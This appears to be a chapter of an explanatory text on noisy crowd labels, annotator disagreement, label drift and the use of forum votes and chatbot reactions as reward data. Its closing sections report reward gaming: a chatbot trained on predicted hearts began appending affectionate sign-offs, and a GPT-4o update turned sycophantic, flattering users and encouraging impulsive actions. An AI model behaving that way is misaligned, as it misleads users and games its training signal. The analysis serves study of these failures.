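| 1 to 3 | majority | majority | minority | majority | majority |
| 4 to 6 | majority | majority | majority | minority | majority |
| 7 to 9 | majority | majority | majority | majority | minority |
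| 10 | minority (cheetah) | minority (cheetah) | majority (leopard) | majority (leopard) | majority (leopard) |
| Agreement with majority | 90% | 90% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

For simplicity, this example assumes that both animals are equally common and that each person is equally accurate on both. Someone who is right 90% of the time is right nine times for every mistake, so Ana's and Ben's answers on photo 10 multiply the odds of a cheetah by 9 × 9 = 81. The other three are right about 2.33 times for every mistake, so their answers multiply the odds of a leopard by 2.33³ ≈ 12.7. The odds are therefore about 6.4 to 1 in favour of a cheetah, a probability of 86%, although most people said leopard. In the next round, Ana's and Ben's estimated accuracy rises to about 98%, the others' falls to about 61%, and the probability of a cheetah exceeds 99%.

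Dawid and Skene's full method estimates a separate error rate for each true class, so it can allow for an annotator who labels half of all cheetahs as leopards but never labels a leopard as a cheetah.

The method assumes that people's errors are independent once we know the true animal. If Ben copied Ana, they would agree on all ten photos, just as they do in the table. The method would treat their agreement as a sign of accuracy and let one person's opinion overrule three others'. Errors that voters share for any other reason have a similar effect. If most people confuse the two animals most of the time, the method will rate the few experts as the least reliable.

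Ordinary tags often don't meet the method's basic requirements, because most Flickr photos have only one tagger and a missing tag doesn't mean that the tag would be wrong. The method suits paid annotation and yes-or-no votes much better, but it still assumes that each item has one right answer, which is doubtful for a question such as whether a song is beautiful.

### Using a gold set

A gold set is a small sample that people have labelled with care. It makes the error rates visible, as the relabelled music clips did, and a researcher can then reverse their effect. Suppose a gold set shows that taggers call 30% of cheetahs *leopard* and 10% of leopards *cheetah*. If *p* is the chance that a photo shows a cheetah, the chance that its label is *cheetah* is

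$$0.7\,p + 0.1\,(1-p) = 0.1 + 0.6\,p$$

A model trained on the tags might predict 0.46 for *cheetah*, so it would answer "leopard". Solving the equation gives *p* = 0.6, and the answer changes to "cheetah".

A table of these rates for every pair of classes is called a transition matrix. Some methods try to estimate it without a gold set by finding examples that almost certainly belong to one class. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports that these methods have performed poorly on real data sets, which often lack such examples.

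The matrix assumes that every cheetah photo is equally likely to be mislabelled. But taggers mislabelled 16% of the 1,000 cheetah photos overall and 60% of the distant ones, so the model predicts 0.40 for *cheetah* on a distant shot. If taggers never call a leopard a cheetah, correcting for the average rate raises this to 0.40/0.84 ≈ 0.48, so the model still wrongly answers "leopard".

Calibration compares the model's existing predictions with the gold set. If 60% of the gold photos with a prediction near 0.12 contain a cat, the researcher reads 0.12 as 60%, without needing to know why tags are missing. The corrected figure is right only on average, though, so it will still be too low for songs with background strumming if songs with no guitar get the same scores. *Image Classification and Retrieval from User-Supplied Tags* (Izadinia, Farhadi and colleagues, 2014) combined calibration with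 a training method designed to tolerate noise. It reported that unfiltered Flickr tags gave results similar to, or better than, those from large hand-labelled databases.

The third use of a gold set is to train on it, either together with the tags or afterwards, as in the fine-tuning of the hashtag models on ImageNet. Training can change the order of the model's predictions, which dividing by a constant cannot. But the gold set has to include the kinds of cases that taggers get wrong. If it contains no distant cheetahs, for example, the model will probably keep labeling them as leopards.

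A gold set for a rare tag requires labeling many clips if they are chosen at random. A random sample of 1,000 music clips would include only about 14 with the tag *guitar*. Sampling tagged and untagged clips separately reduces the number needed, but the researcher must then weight the results by how common each group is. Without that weighting, listeners would appear to tag 58% of the clips that contain a guitar instead of 2%. The people who label the gold set must also know more than the taggers, or they will repeat the taggers' mistakes.

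### Methods that look for suspicious labels

Many newer methods look for wrong labels without using a gold set or the taggers' identities. Early in training, a model tends to fit correct labels better than wrong ones, so a high cross-entropy on an example suggests that its label is wrong. In Co-Teaching, two networks train side by side, and each selects the examples with low cross-entropy for the other to learn from. DivideMix sorts labels into probably correct and probably wrong, and replaces the probably wrong ones with the model's own predictions.

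The same test can discard correct labels on unusual photos, because they are hard to fit, and keep mistakes that most taggers make about a certain kind of photo, because those are easy to fit. Co-Teaching and similar methods also typically require knowing the share of wrong labels in advance, which researchers rarely do.

Ma and colleagues tested ten noisy-label methods on seven collections of medical images. Four collections had artificial noise. The other three, two of eye scans and one of chest X-rays, had errors from clinical practice. Performance dropped substantially when noise was heavy or real, and they judged current methods inadequate for such data. Selecting examples was especially difficult when some diseases were much rarer than others. Their modification, which sets a separate selection threshold for each disease among other changes, improved the methods that reuse suspicious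 images without their labels.

In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) investigated why the type of error matters. They simulated label noise by blurring or otherwise degrading images and having a pool of classifiers label the results. For example, a photo of a dog came to resemble a black cat as it lost contrast, and its label changed to *cat*. Co-Teaching and DivideMix failed on some of these data sets in ways they did not at similar noise levels when the errors came from less accurate labellers. A researcher who knows only that 20% of the labels are wrong therefore can't tell whether either method will work.

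Neither benchmark used tags. Doctors who misread a scan give it a wrong label, whereas nearly all the errors in the music data were omissions, with roughly 168,000 missing *guitar* tags and about 66 false ones. In 2017, Choi and colleagues knew of no noisy-label method suited to items that have several true tags and whose errors are mostly missing tags. Good results on medical images would not show that a method can handle errors of this kind.

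## Whose judgement do crowd labels record, and does it stay the same?

Methods for correcting tags compare them with the answers of careful judges, usually on the assumption that careful judges agree. That assumption is reasonable when a tag names something like a cheetah or a guitar. But judges can disagree about whether a post is offensive or which of two replies is better, and their answers may be different in ten years. Even for photos of animals, someone has to decide which words count as labels.

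### Words from American users

Singh and colleagues built SWAG's vocabulary from hashtags that US users had put on public Instagram posts more than once, then used it to collect photos from nearly every country. Their WordNet filter covers only English, so it excluded a Brazilian's dog photo if the only tag was *#cachorro*. The Brazilian photos in the training set therefore came from people who tag in English, who may photograph different things from other Brazilians.

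Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their models work less well in countries where people don't speak English, and they blame the English hashtags. On Dollar Street, a collection of photos of household objects from around the world, the model was more accurate for the US and Europe than for most other places. On a much larger private collection from 15 countries, accuracy varied by only about five percentage points.

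For some classes, accuracy differs more between countries than these averages show. Singh and colleagues compared countries in pairs and found that, for up to 35% of classes, the model's accuracy in one country was less than 80% of its accuracy in the other. By this measure the model did best in the US and worst in Egypt and Nigeria, although Brazil and Japan had the lowest average accuracy.

The researchers also looked for harmful associations. They had the model predict five hashtags for each photo of a person, then compared how often each hashtag came up for different groups. The model predicted #makeup and #bikini more often for women, and #football and #basketball more often for men. On UTK Faces, a public collection of face photos, it predicted #mugshot and #prison more often for Black people.

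Either the model had learned a racist association or the test photos included mug shots. Singh and colleagues found that some of the photos seemed to come from a mug shot website and disproportionately showed Black people. They then ran the model on 178,448 Instagram photos with skin tone labels, and it predicted #mugshot seven times for people with the lightest skin and once for people with the darkest. Eight predictions are too few to establish a difference in either direction, and skin tone is a poor substitute for race, so the question remains open, as the researchers say.

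These tests covered only the layer that predicts hashtags, which Meta withheld. They didn't measure whether the released models would easily learn such associations when someone fine-tunes them on photos of people.

The vocabulary filter had no category for people, but the model still predicted #kid for young children and #elder for people in their eighties. These words probably passed the filter because a kid is also a young goat and an elder is also a shrub. Singh and colleagues give a similar explanation for #rip, which is on the list because a shirt can have a rip, although Instagram users often use it to mean "rest in peace".

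### Categories from a dictionary

ImageNet's creators also took their categories from WordNet, which experts at Princeton University developed in the 1980s, and the categories for people turned out worse. For each category, ImageNet's creators collected candidate photos from image search engines and paid Mechanical Turk workers to click on the ones that fit.

Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairer Datasets*, reviewed ImageNet's 2,832 categories for people. The team included Fei-Fei Li, one of ImageNet's creators. Twelve graduate students flagged any category that was offensive, such as a slur, or that could offend when misapplied, such as a religion or a sexual orientation. They flagged 1,593 categories, or 56%. The researchers judged that only 158 of the remaining 1,239 describe something a photo can show. "Philanthropist" is harmless, for example, but nobody can tell from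 a photo whether a person is one.

The Mechanical Turk workers had little chance to prevent this. They saw a category, its definition and some photos, and had to pick the photos that matched. Nobody asked them whether the category made sense. ImageNet required more agreement among workers for categories that were hard to picture, but this doesn't help if workers share a stereotype of what a philanthropist looks like.

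*Excavating AI*, by Crawford and Paglen, cites an ImageNet photo of a child in sunglasses labelled "failure, loser, non-starter, unsuccessful person" and one of a woman asleep on a plane labelled "snob". To show the public what a model learns from such labels, Crawford and Paglen trained one on ImageNet's person categories alone and let people upload their own photos to it. When ImageNet's team announced that it would remove about half of the person images, they welcomed the step but doubted how far "technical de-biasing" could go (The Art Newspaper, 2019).

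The two sides disagree less than that suggests. Yang and colleagues say that "safe" means only that a category's name isn't offensive, and that inferring the category from a photo may still be impossible, useless or unethical. Their review relied on the judgement of twelve students in one university department, and they planned to let the public report more categories.

Little of this affects the accuracy scores of the hashtag models, because the 1,000 classes in the standard ImageNet test include only three kinds of people: scuba divers, bridegrooms and baseball players. But it shows that expert categories need checking as much as hashtags do. WordNet's editors had good reason to include insults in a dictionary, but the insults became a problem when someone reused the dictionary as a list of things to recognise.

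### Telling disagreement from error

Even with a sensible list, people may choose different labels for the same item. Berendt and Hanser (2007), in *Tags are not Metadata, but "Just More Content"*, asked five graduate students to assign 100 blog posts to subjects from a list of 165. They measured agreement between two sets of labels by dividing the number of shared labels by the number of distinct labels in both sets combined. On average, a student's labels scored 0.39 against the group's consensus, which generally included any label that at least two students had chosen. Each student had helped to form that consensus, so agreement with an independent panel would probably have been lower.

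One post was about a television series in which a Muslim man infiltrates a terrorist group. One student labelled it religion and TV, and another labelled it politics. Both answers are defensible. Berendt and Hanser suspected the first student had judged by the opening lines and the second had read to the end. They argue that the idea of a single gold standard may be meaningless for social media.

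Some of the disagreement came from overlapping options in the list. If one student chose *religion* and another *theology*, their agreement was zero, though they meant nearly the same thing. Some students also clearly misunderstood posts, and none was a native English speaker. A low agreement score therefore reflects mistakes and flaws in the list as well as differences of opinion.

The votes on a single item can't separate these causes. Suppose six out of ten raters call a post toxic. Perhaps everyone found it borderline and had a 60% chance of saying "toxic", or six people are convinced that it is toxic and four are convinced that it isn't. The difference appears if the same people rate ten similar posts. If everyone is undecided, each rater has only about a 0.6% chance (0.6¹⁰) of calling all ten toxic. If there are two camps, six of the raters will call all ten toxic.

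This test needs a record of who gave each rating. Asking the same people again some weeks later also helps, because they are more likely to correct a slip than to change a firm opinion. Dawid and Skene's method assumes one right answer, so it would rate the four dissenters as inaccurate.

### Who finds a post toxic?

For toxic language, some of the disagreement follows raters' beliefs. In two studies reported in *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked American raters how offensive and how racist they found social media posts, and about their politics and attitudes. In the first, 641 people rated the same 15 posts. Five expressed prejudice against Black people, five were harmless posts in African American English (a group of dialects common among Black Americans), and five contained swearing that wasn't aimed at anyone.

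The table shows correlations between raters' attitudes and their average ratings. A correlation of 1 or −1 would mean that one perfectly predicts the other, and 0 would mean that they have no linear relation. A dash means that the researchers found no clear link.

| Rater's attitude | Anti-Black posts, rated racist | African American English, rated racist | Swearing, rated offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
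| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 | – |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.53 | – | – |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 0.08 (borderline) | 0.17 |
| Traditional values | −0.24 | – | 0.25 |

The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with the other. Racist beliefs account for about a third of the variation in ratings of how racist the anti-Black posts were, but for less than 1% of the variation for African American English. The larger figure is partly due to overlap between the scale for racist beliefs and the posts. The scale measures, among other things, whether people deny that racial inequality exists, and one of the posts claims that anti-Black racism isn't a big deal. Somebody who agrees with that post will naturally not call it racist. The reason for the low rating makes no difference to a training set, though.

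Raters' own race mattered less than their beliefs. Black raters rated the offensiveness of the anti-Black posts at 3.85 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.59 for white raters, and the two groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of posts in African American English. A researcher who recruits equal numbers of Black and white raters could therefore still get an unbalanced range of opinion.

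The second study was closer to ordinary annotation, with 571 posts and six raters for each. Raters with racist beliefs again tended to give anti-Black posts lower ratings, and conservative raters found posts in African American English more offensive and more racist. Some of these posts contained swearing or slurs, which may explain why this pattern was clearer than in the first study.

Sap and colleagues also compared these ratings with the scores of Perspective API, a widely used commercial toxicity detector. For anti-Black posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people low in them. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and they call the analysis a pilot. Both correlations are low, so the detector didn't closely match either group.

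If groups differ, the make-up of the crowd can decide the label. Suppose that 80% of one group would call a certain post toxic and 30% of another group would. If *w* is the first group's share of the raters, the expected share of "toxic" votes is

$$0.8\,w + 0.3\,(1-w) = 0.3 + 0.5\,w$$

This is above one half whenever *w* is above 0.4, so a crowd with 45% from the first group will tend to label the post toxic, and a crowd with 35% will tend to label it harmless.

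### Preferences within and between countries

The same question arises when people choose between replies from a language model. PRISM, a data set that Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, was an early attempt to record how such choices differ. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that PRISM contains 27,172 comparisons by 1,500 people and records who made each one. But about 99% of the comparisons are in English, and only one person judged each prompt. Researchers can use PRISM to compare the tendencies of different groups, but not to see whether two people would choose differently from the same replies.

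Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, first surveyed 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, using samples that were nationally representative for age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts with four replies in their own language. Two replies leaned towards opposite values, one was balanced, and the fourth was the standard answer from Llama, Meta's language model. The main analysis used two contrasts from an international survey of values, one between secular and traditional values and the other between self-expression and "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security.

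In all five countries, most people scored near the middle, but substantial numbers fell into every combination of the two contrasts. A single set of preferences for each country would therefore misrepresent many of its people. Zhang and colleagues then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. In English, nearly all of the models' answers leaned towards secular and self-expression values, and only 41% of the human scores fell within the models' range. In Hindi, some models shifted towards traditional and survival values.

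The gap between people and models may be somewhat exaggerated. The researchers chose replies that differed in their values, which may have drawn people's attention to those values. They also left out cases where someone preferred the standard Llama answer, so the main figures don't count people's preference for the usual style.

People can only choose from the replies they are shown. If every reply to "I'm struggling with a loss" is secular, a religious person's choice doesn't reveal that she would have liked a mention of faith. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four replies from a model in the usual way, the set included a traditional reply only 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time. When they asked a model to write four replies "that represent diverse values", these figures rose to 60% and 53%.

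The researchers tested the effect on training with prompts from PRISM. A GPT-4o model, standing in for a person with fixed values, picked the reply that best matched one of the four values, and they trained models on its choices. With PRISM's original replies, fine-tuning hardly moved the models towards the chosen value. With the more varied replies, the fine-tuned models beat the original models about 70% to 90% of the time. Because the judge was consistent, this is good evidence that a narrow choice of replies hides preferences, although real people are less consistent.

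Zhang and colleagues used the second method to collect Community Alignment, a public data set of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are not in English. At least ten people judged the replies to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions on the same replies differ. Annotators also explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons, which can help to distinguish considered choices from careless ones. The annotators were paid workers from a data labelling platform, not a random sample. The researchers balanced a subset of 2,215 annotators by age, gender and ethnicity, but the toxicity results suggest that this doesn't guarantee a balance of views.

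### One answer or the whole spread?

Sap and colleagues argue that combining toxicity ratings into a majority vote is inadequate and suggest modelling how the ratings vary. The simplest way is to train on the share of raters who chose each label, as with the tags on the cheetah photo. If six out of ten people call a post toxic, the target is 0.6 instead of 1. A moderator can then treat a post predicted at 0.6 differently from one at 0.98. If the model also receives information about the raters, it can predict how a particular group would respond.

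There are also good reasons to want a single answer. A moderator has to leave a post up or take it down. A site can also define what it forbids and train annotators to judge posts by that definition rather than by their own feelings. Sap and colleagues note that many older data sets did this, although researchers still found bias against African American English in some of them.

Measuring a share precisely also takes many raters. With six, the estimate of a true 50% share has a standard error of about 20 percentage points, so two such posts can easily get shares of 33% and 67% by chance. Reducing the error to five points takes 100 raters per post. A share describes only the people who happened to rate the post, unless somebody reweights the groups or combines them by another rule.

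When raters disagree about an animal's species, the disagreement mostly reflects ignorance, and one expert answer is better. But disagreement about offensiveness or advice is part of what a researcher needs to know. In either case it makes sense to keep the individual ratings, because they can't be recovered from the majority label. The main drawback is the risk to raters' privacy, especially if the records include their scores for racist beliefs.

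### How labels go out of date

Labels can also stop matching current judgements when the meaning of a word, the people who tag, the items they tag or the tools they use change. Each of these changes affects an old model differently.

The sudden growth of the Delicious tag *ajax* reflected a change in meaning. Golder and Huberman explain that the word had come to stand for a set of web technologies that previously had no shared name. A model trained on the earlier bookmarks wouldn't apply the tag to pages about these technologies. Old and new bookmarks together would include similar pages with and without the tag, so a model trained on both would give the tag too low a probability.

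Individual users also change how they tag over time. One person in Golder and Huberman's data didn't use a certain tag until about his 2,500th bookmark, then used it often. The tag may be missing from his earlier bookmarks only because he hadn't yet thought of the distinction it marks.

A fixed list of categories doesn't prevent this kind of drift, because the language around it still changes. Yang and colleagues point out that some of WordNet's terms are no longer appropriate and that what people find offensive keeps changing. Libraries have had the same problem. Crawford and Paglen recall that the Library of Congress filed books on gay and lesbian themes under "Abnormal Sexual Relations, Including Sexual Crimes" until campaigners got this changed in 1972.

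A change in who tags can alter the labels even if nobody changes their mind. In the example with two groups, suppose the first group's share of the raters falls from 60% to 30% as a site grows. The expected share of "toxic" votes on the same post falls from 60% to 45%, so the majority label changes to "not toxic". A model trained on the old labels would keep applying the early users' standards, and its owners might conclude that it had become too strict. Delicious could have undergone a similar change, since many of its users in 2005 seemed to have a strong technical background.

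A model can go wrong when the items change, even if every old label is still correct. Suppose that half of the photos in a training set showed cheetahs and half showed leopards, and that the model gives a blurred photo a 60% chance of being a cheetah, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If only one in ten of today's photos shows a cheetah, multiplying those odds by 1/9 gives the corrected odds of 1 to 6, or a chance of about 14%. The model should now answer "leopard". This correction works only if cheetahs and leopards look the same in the photos as before. If people have started to post drone footage, the model needs new examples.

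Changes to a site's tagging tools can change its labels abruptly. If a site starts suggesting tags, the suggested words become more common, and a researcher who sees only the counts might think users' interests had changed.

### Finding the cause with a dated gold set

A gold set can reveal drift if it records when the judges labelled each item and what instructions they followed. The researcher keeps the old model unchanged and tests it on old and new photos. Judges label both sets of photos twice, once by the old instructions and once by current usage. The scores might look like this:

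| Photos | Labels by the 2016 instructions | Labels by 2026 usage |
|---|---|---|
| From 2016 | 90% | 72% |
| From 2026 | 88% | 70% |

In this invented example, switching to new photos lowers the model's score by two points, while switching to current usage lowers it by 18, so the photos are evidently not the main problem. If both scores in the top row were 90% and both in the bottom row were 70%, the photos would be the cause and the researcher should collect new ones. With 400 photos in each set, chance alone could explain a difference of two points but not one of 18.

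An 18-point drop could still mean either that the word has changed its meaning or that the 2026 judges are a different sort of people. The researcher can ask some of the original judges to label the 2016 photos again. If their answers now match the new panel's, usage has changed for them too. If they repeat their old answers, the new panel probably differs from the old one. The researcher can also have half of the judges work without suggestions to check for the effect of tools.

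### When a model supplies the label

Some crowd labels may come from language models rather than people. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West had workers on Mechanical Turk summarise abstracts, and looked for signs of machine-written text in the summaries and the workers' keystrokes. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. In a follow-up study, the estimate was around 30%, and about half that when the researchers asked workers not to use a language model or made it harder to use one, for example by blocking copy and paste.

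These figures are for writing, which takes much more effort than clicking on a label, so they don't necessarily apply to tags or votes. They are also a poor guide to current use, because today's models are far more capable and can operate a web page themselves. Blocking copy and paste doesn't stop a worker from asking a model which of two replies is better and clicking on its choice.

If four workers out of ten take their answers from the same model, their four votes amount to one opinion. Using different models may not help much, because the 21 models' answers expressed such similar values. A data set meant to record how people differ would then record the models' preferences as those of people from five countries.

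Models can also affect tags openly, when a site suggests words and later trains its next model on the tags that users accept. Suppose that 60% of people would call a certain animal *cougar* and 40% *puma*, two names for the same species. The model suggests the more common word. If a third of users accept the suggestion and the others type what they would have typed anyway, the share for *cougar* is

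$$\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.6 \approx 0.73$$

The next model is trained on these tags, which overstate how much people agree. Suppose that usage changes and only 40% of people would still type *cougar* unprompted. If a third of users accept the model's suggestion, *cougar* still gets 60% of the tags, so the model goes on suggesting it. *Cougar* loses its majority only when fewer than a quarter of people would type it unprompted. An acceptance rate of one third is realistic, since suggestions had roughly that effect in Bollen and Halpin's experiment. If half of users accepted, *cougar* would keep at least half of the tags even if nobody typed it unprompted any more.

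A site can break this loop by recording which tags began as suggestions and by showing no suggestions to a small random group of users. That group's tags show what people would type unprompted, and because the site collects them continuously, they also show when usage changes.

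## What happens when community votes become preference and reward data?

A site that suggests tags influences the labels it uses to train its next model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback creates a tighter loop, because the model being trained also writes the replies that the reward model scores. Paying people to choose between replies is expensive, while forums and chatbots collect votes for free.

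### Upvotes as training pairs

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) is an early study from the AI company Anthropic that used votes much as Facebook's researchers had used hashtags. Anthropic's researchers first trained a reward model on millions of pairs from public websites, then fine-tuned it on a much smaller set of pairs for a particular task.

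Most of the pairs came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users vote on answers and the person who asked can accept one. Askell and colleagues gave an answer with *u* upvotes the score

$$\text{score} = \text{round}\big(\log_2(1+u)\big) + \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the asker accepted it} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and gave answers with a negative total a score of −1. They then picked two answers to the same question with different scores and treated the higher one as better. Three upvotes make a score of 2 and seven make 3, so these two answers can form a pair. Answers with 100 and 120 upvotes both score 7, so they can't. Acceptance is worth about as much as doubling the votes.

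Taking the logarithm of upvotes keeps small differences between popular answers from counting, but they still count between answers with few upvotes. An answer with three upvotes ranks above an answer with one, although two passing readers could account for the difference. Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of general quality, since the asker knows which answer solved their problem but may not know whether it is good advice for anyone else.

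The Stack Exchange data supplied 5.8 million pairs and Reddit another 1.1 million. For Reddit, Askell and colleagues compared comments made at the same point in a discussion and treated the one with more upvotes as better. They kept only forums they thought had good data, but these included both *askscience*, where people presumably upvote clear explanations, and *Showerthoughts*, where they presumably upvote amusing thoughts.

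A further 1.4 million pairs came from Wikipedia edits that reversed suspected vandalism, with the restored text as the better version. These labels reflect an editor's decision rather than a vote count. A model can learn from them to recognise misleading or irrelevant text, but not to tell a good article from a mediocre one.

For each pair, Askell and colleagues trained the model to reduce

$$L = \log\left(1 + e^{\,r_{\text{bad}} - r_{\text{good}}}\right)$$

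where *r* is the model's score. This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives to the observed choice. If both texts get the same score, the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, the same as for a coin toss. If the better text scores two points higher, the loss falls to 0.13.

Pretraining on votes helped larger models learn new tasks, such as choosing the better of two summaries, from little data. With 500 pairs for fine-tuning, the benefit was clear only in models with more than about a billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

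Training on votes first helped more when Askell and colleagues discarded part of the ranking. They replaced each comparison between a better and a worse text with two easier ones. The model had to score the better text higher with the word "GOOD" in front of it than with "BAD", and the worse text higher with "BAD" than with "GOOD". This raised accuracy after fine-tuning by about five percentage points with 500 pairs and two points with 5,000. They suspect that a model trained on the original ranking learns how a website ranks texts by popularity, then has to unlearn that ranking for a task with different standards. Votes, like hashtags, seem more useful for teaching a model to recognize relevant features than for supplying its final answers.

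### Allowing for early comments

A Reddit comment posted an hour after a question has more time to collect votes than one posted the next day. Askell and colleagues compared only the vote counts, so some of their "better" comments may have scored higher because they were posted earlier. Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues released the Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (SHP) with 385,563 pairs from 18 Reddit forums. To offset the advantage of posting early, SHP includes a pair only if the higher-scoring comment was posted no earlier than the other.

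A pair of comments goes into the data set only if the later comment has the higher score, because an earlier comment may have scored higher only because more people saw it. For example, if a comment posted at nine o'clock gets 40 points and one posted at noon gets 60, the pair is included. With the scores reversed, it is left out.

This rule removes an obvious bias, but the winner in every remaining pair is the later comment, unless both were posted at the same time. Anything more common in late comments will therefore be more common among the winners, even if voters are indifferent to it. For example, if late commenters often refer to earlier replies, a reward model could learn to score comments higher for such references. A researcher could check for this by training a second model to predict which of two comments came later and seeing whether its predictions agree with the reward model's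 scores.

The data set's creators acknowledge that posting times don't remove the effect of visible scores on later voters. They also warn that the preferred comment isn't necessarily the more factual one. Reddit's users, they note, are disproportionately male and from Western, English-speaking countries. They chose forums where they expected people to value helpful answers, and required each comment to have at least one upvote.

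A language model fine-tuned on all of SHP predicted the preferred comment in 72% to 73% of test pairs overall, and in 65% to 80% on individual forums. Models trained on one forum did poorly on unrelated ones, so voters on a cooking forum and a car repair forum evidently reward different things. Accuracy was higher when the two comments' scores were much further apart. On one cooking forum, training only on pairs where the preferred comment had at least twice the other's score also improved results on most of the test data.

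### Ratings, hearts and arenas

Volunteers can rate chatbot replies directly. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset of 161,443 messages in 35 languages, with 461,292 quality ratings, that more than 13,500 volunteers helped to produce. Unlike people who upvote a post, these volunteers were asked to judge quality. However, each message has fewer than three ratings on average, so one unusual opinion can make a big difference. The ratings also reflect the tastes of people willing to volunteer for an open AI project, who may not resemble most chatbot users.

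Reactions in a commercial chatbot come from its actual users, but they are rare. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the heart that users of Meta's chatbot can put on a reply, and found that only about 0.1% of messages got one. Hearts were concentrated in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to end a chat warmly.

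Han and colleagues preferred hearts to thumbs-up partly because hearts better predicted whether new users would return. For each additional ten percentage points of first-day replies that a user gave a heart, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. The researchers controlled for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but this is only a correlation, and people may return because the chatbot is pleasant rather than because its answers are good.

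Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million replies, treating every reply without a heart as a negative example. They included enough extra replies with hearts to make these 10% of the data. Missing hearts pose a similar problem to missing music tags, since most people who like a reply carry on without sending a heart. Somebody who receives a correct spreadsheet formula is probably less likely to send one than somebody comforted after a breakup, so the reward model will tend to score comforting replies higher. It also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because people rarely react warmly when a chatbot declines a request.

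*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) describes how chatbot arenas such as LMArena work. A user types any prompt, reads replies from two anonymous models, and votes for one. The site then uses the Bradley-Terry model to turn the votes into a score for each model. Hiding the names prevents people from voting for a favourite company, unless they can recognise its model. But users choose the prompts, and a model's win rate varies widely between languages and subjects, so its place on the leaderboard depends partly on the mix of prompts. Voters may also prefer a confident answer that they can't check.

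### Why errors matter more when a model is trained on the scores

When an image classifier learns from noisy hashtags, many of the random errors average out, and the classifier's mistakes don't affect which photos it later has to classify. Reinforcement learning searches for replies that a reward model scores highly, so it favours replies the model overrates as well as good ones.

A simple version of this search generates several replies and keeps the one with the highest reward. Suppose the reward is

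$$R = Q + E$$

where *Q* is the reply's true quality and *E* is the reward model's error. Assume that the two are independent and follow normal distributions, each with a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation of the reward is then √2 ≈ 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen reply's reward is about 2.51 × 1.41 ≈ 3.55 above average. Since quality and error contribute equally to the spread, each accounts for half of this, or about 1.8.

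The chosen reply is much better than average, but only half as much better as its reward suggests. Choosing from more replies increases the error in the reward as fast as it increases the quality of the reply.

| Number of replies | Gain in quality | Gain in error | Gain in quality if the reward had no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

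If the errors have twice the spread of quality, the best of 100 replies gains about 1.1 in quality and 4.5 in error.

In these examples, more searching still produces better replies, but it may not if the reward model greatly overrates a particular feature. Suppose one reply in 100 ends with an affectionate phrase that adds ten points to the reward and nothing to the quality. A set of 100 replies has a 63% chance of including at least one with the phrase, and such a reply will almost always be chosen, however good the others are. The average gain in quality falls from about 1.8 to about 0.8. If training then makes the phrase more common, it will appear in nearly every set of replies.

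Han and colleagues at Meta trained a language model with their heart predictor alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, which were based on expert annotators' judgements. At each step, they generated four replies to a prompt and trained the model on the selected one, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. When the heart reward had too much influence, the model began to end its replies with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!"

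Live tests compared three versions, with at least a million prompts for each. The weights were always 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety.

| Weight on hearts | Change in the rate of hearts |
|---|---|
| 0 | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% |
| 0.3 | +28% |

If the first version received hearts on about 0.1% of its replies, the 28% increase amounts to about three extra hearts per 10,000 replies. With this many prompts, a difference of that size is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the two versions trained on hearts had lower average scores for helpfulness and safety, and helpfulness fell more at the higher weight. Han and colleagues write in their introduction that training maintained both qualities, which fits the version with a weight of 0.1 better, since its helpfulness score fell only slightly.

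The heart predictor had looked very reliable before this, since its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the actual rate of hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. But nobody had trained those versions to score well on it. A goodbye at the end of a pleasant conversation can be a good predictor of a heart without being what made the conversation pleasant. Once training rewards goodbyes directly, the model can add them to any conversation.

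The prediction was also right in that users did give more hearts to the new versions, whose tone Han and colleagues describe as more positive and "bubbly". The main fault was therefore the choice of hearts as a measure of quality, and even a reward model that predicted hearts perfectly would share that fault.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a more public failure with user feedback. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made the model too quick to flatter and agree with users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began to restore the previous version the next day.

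The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered these ratings often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. It also thought user feedback had probably made the problem worse, because such feedback can favour agreeable replies.

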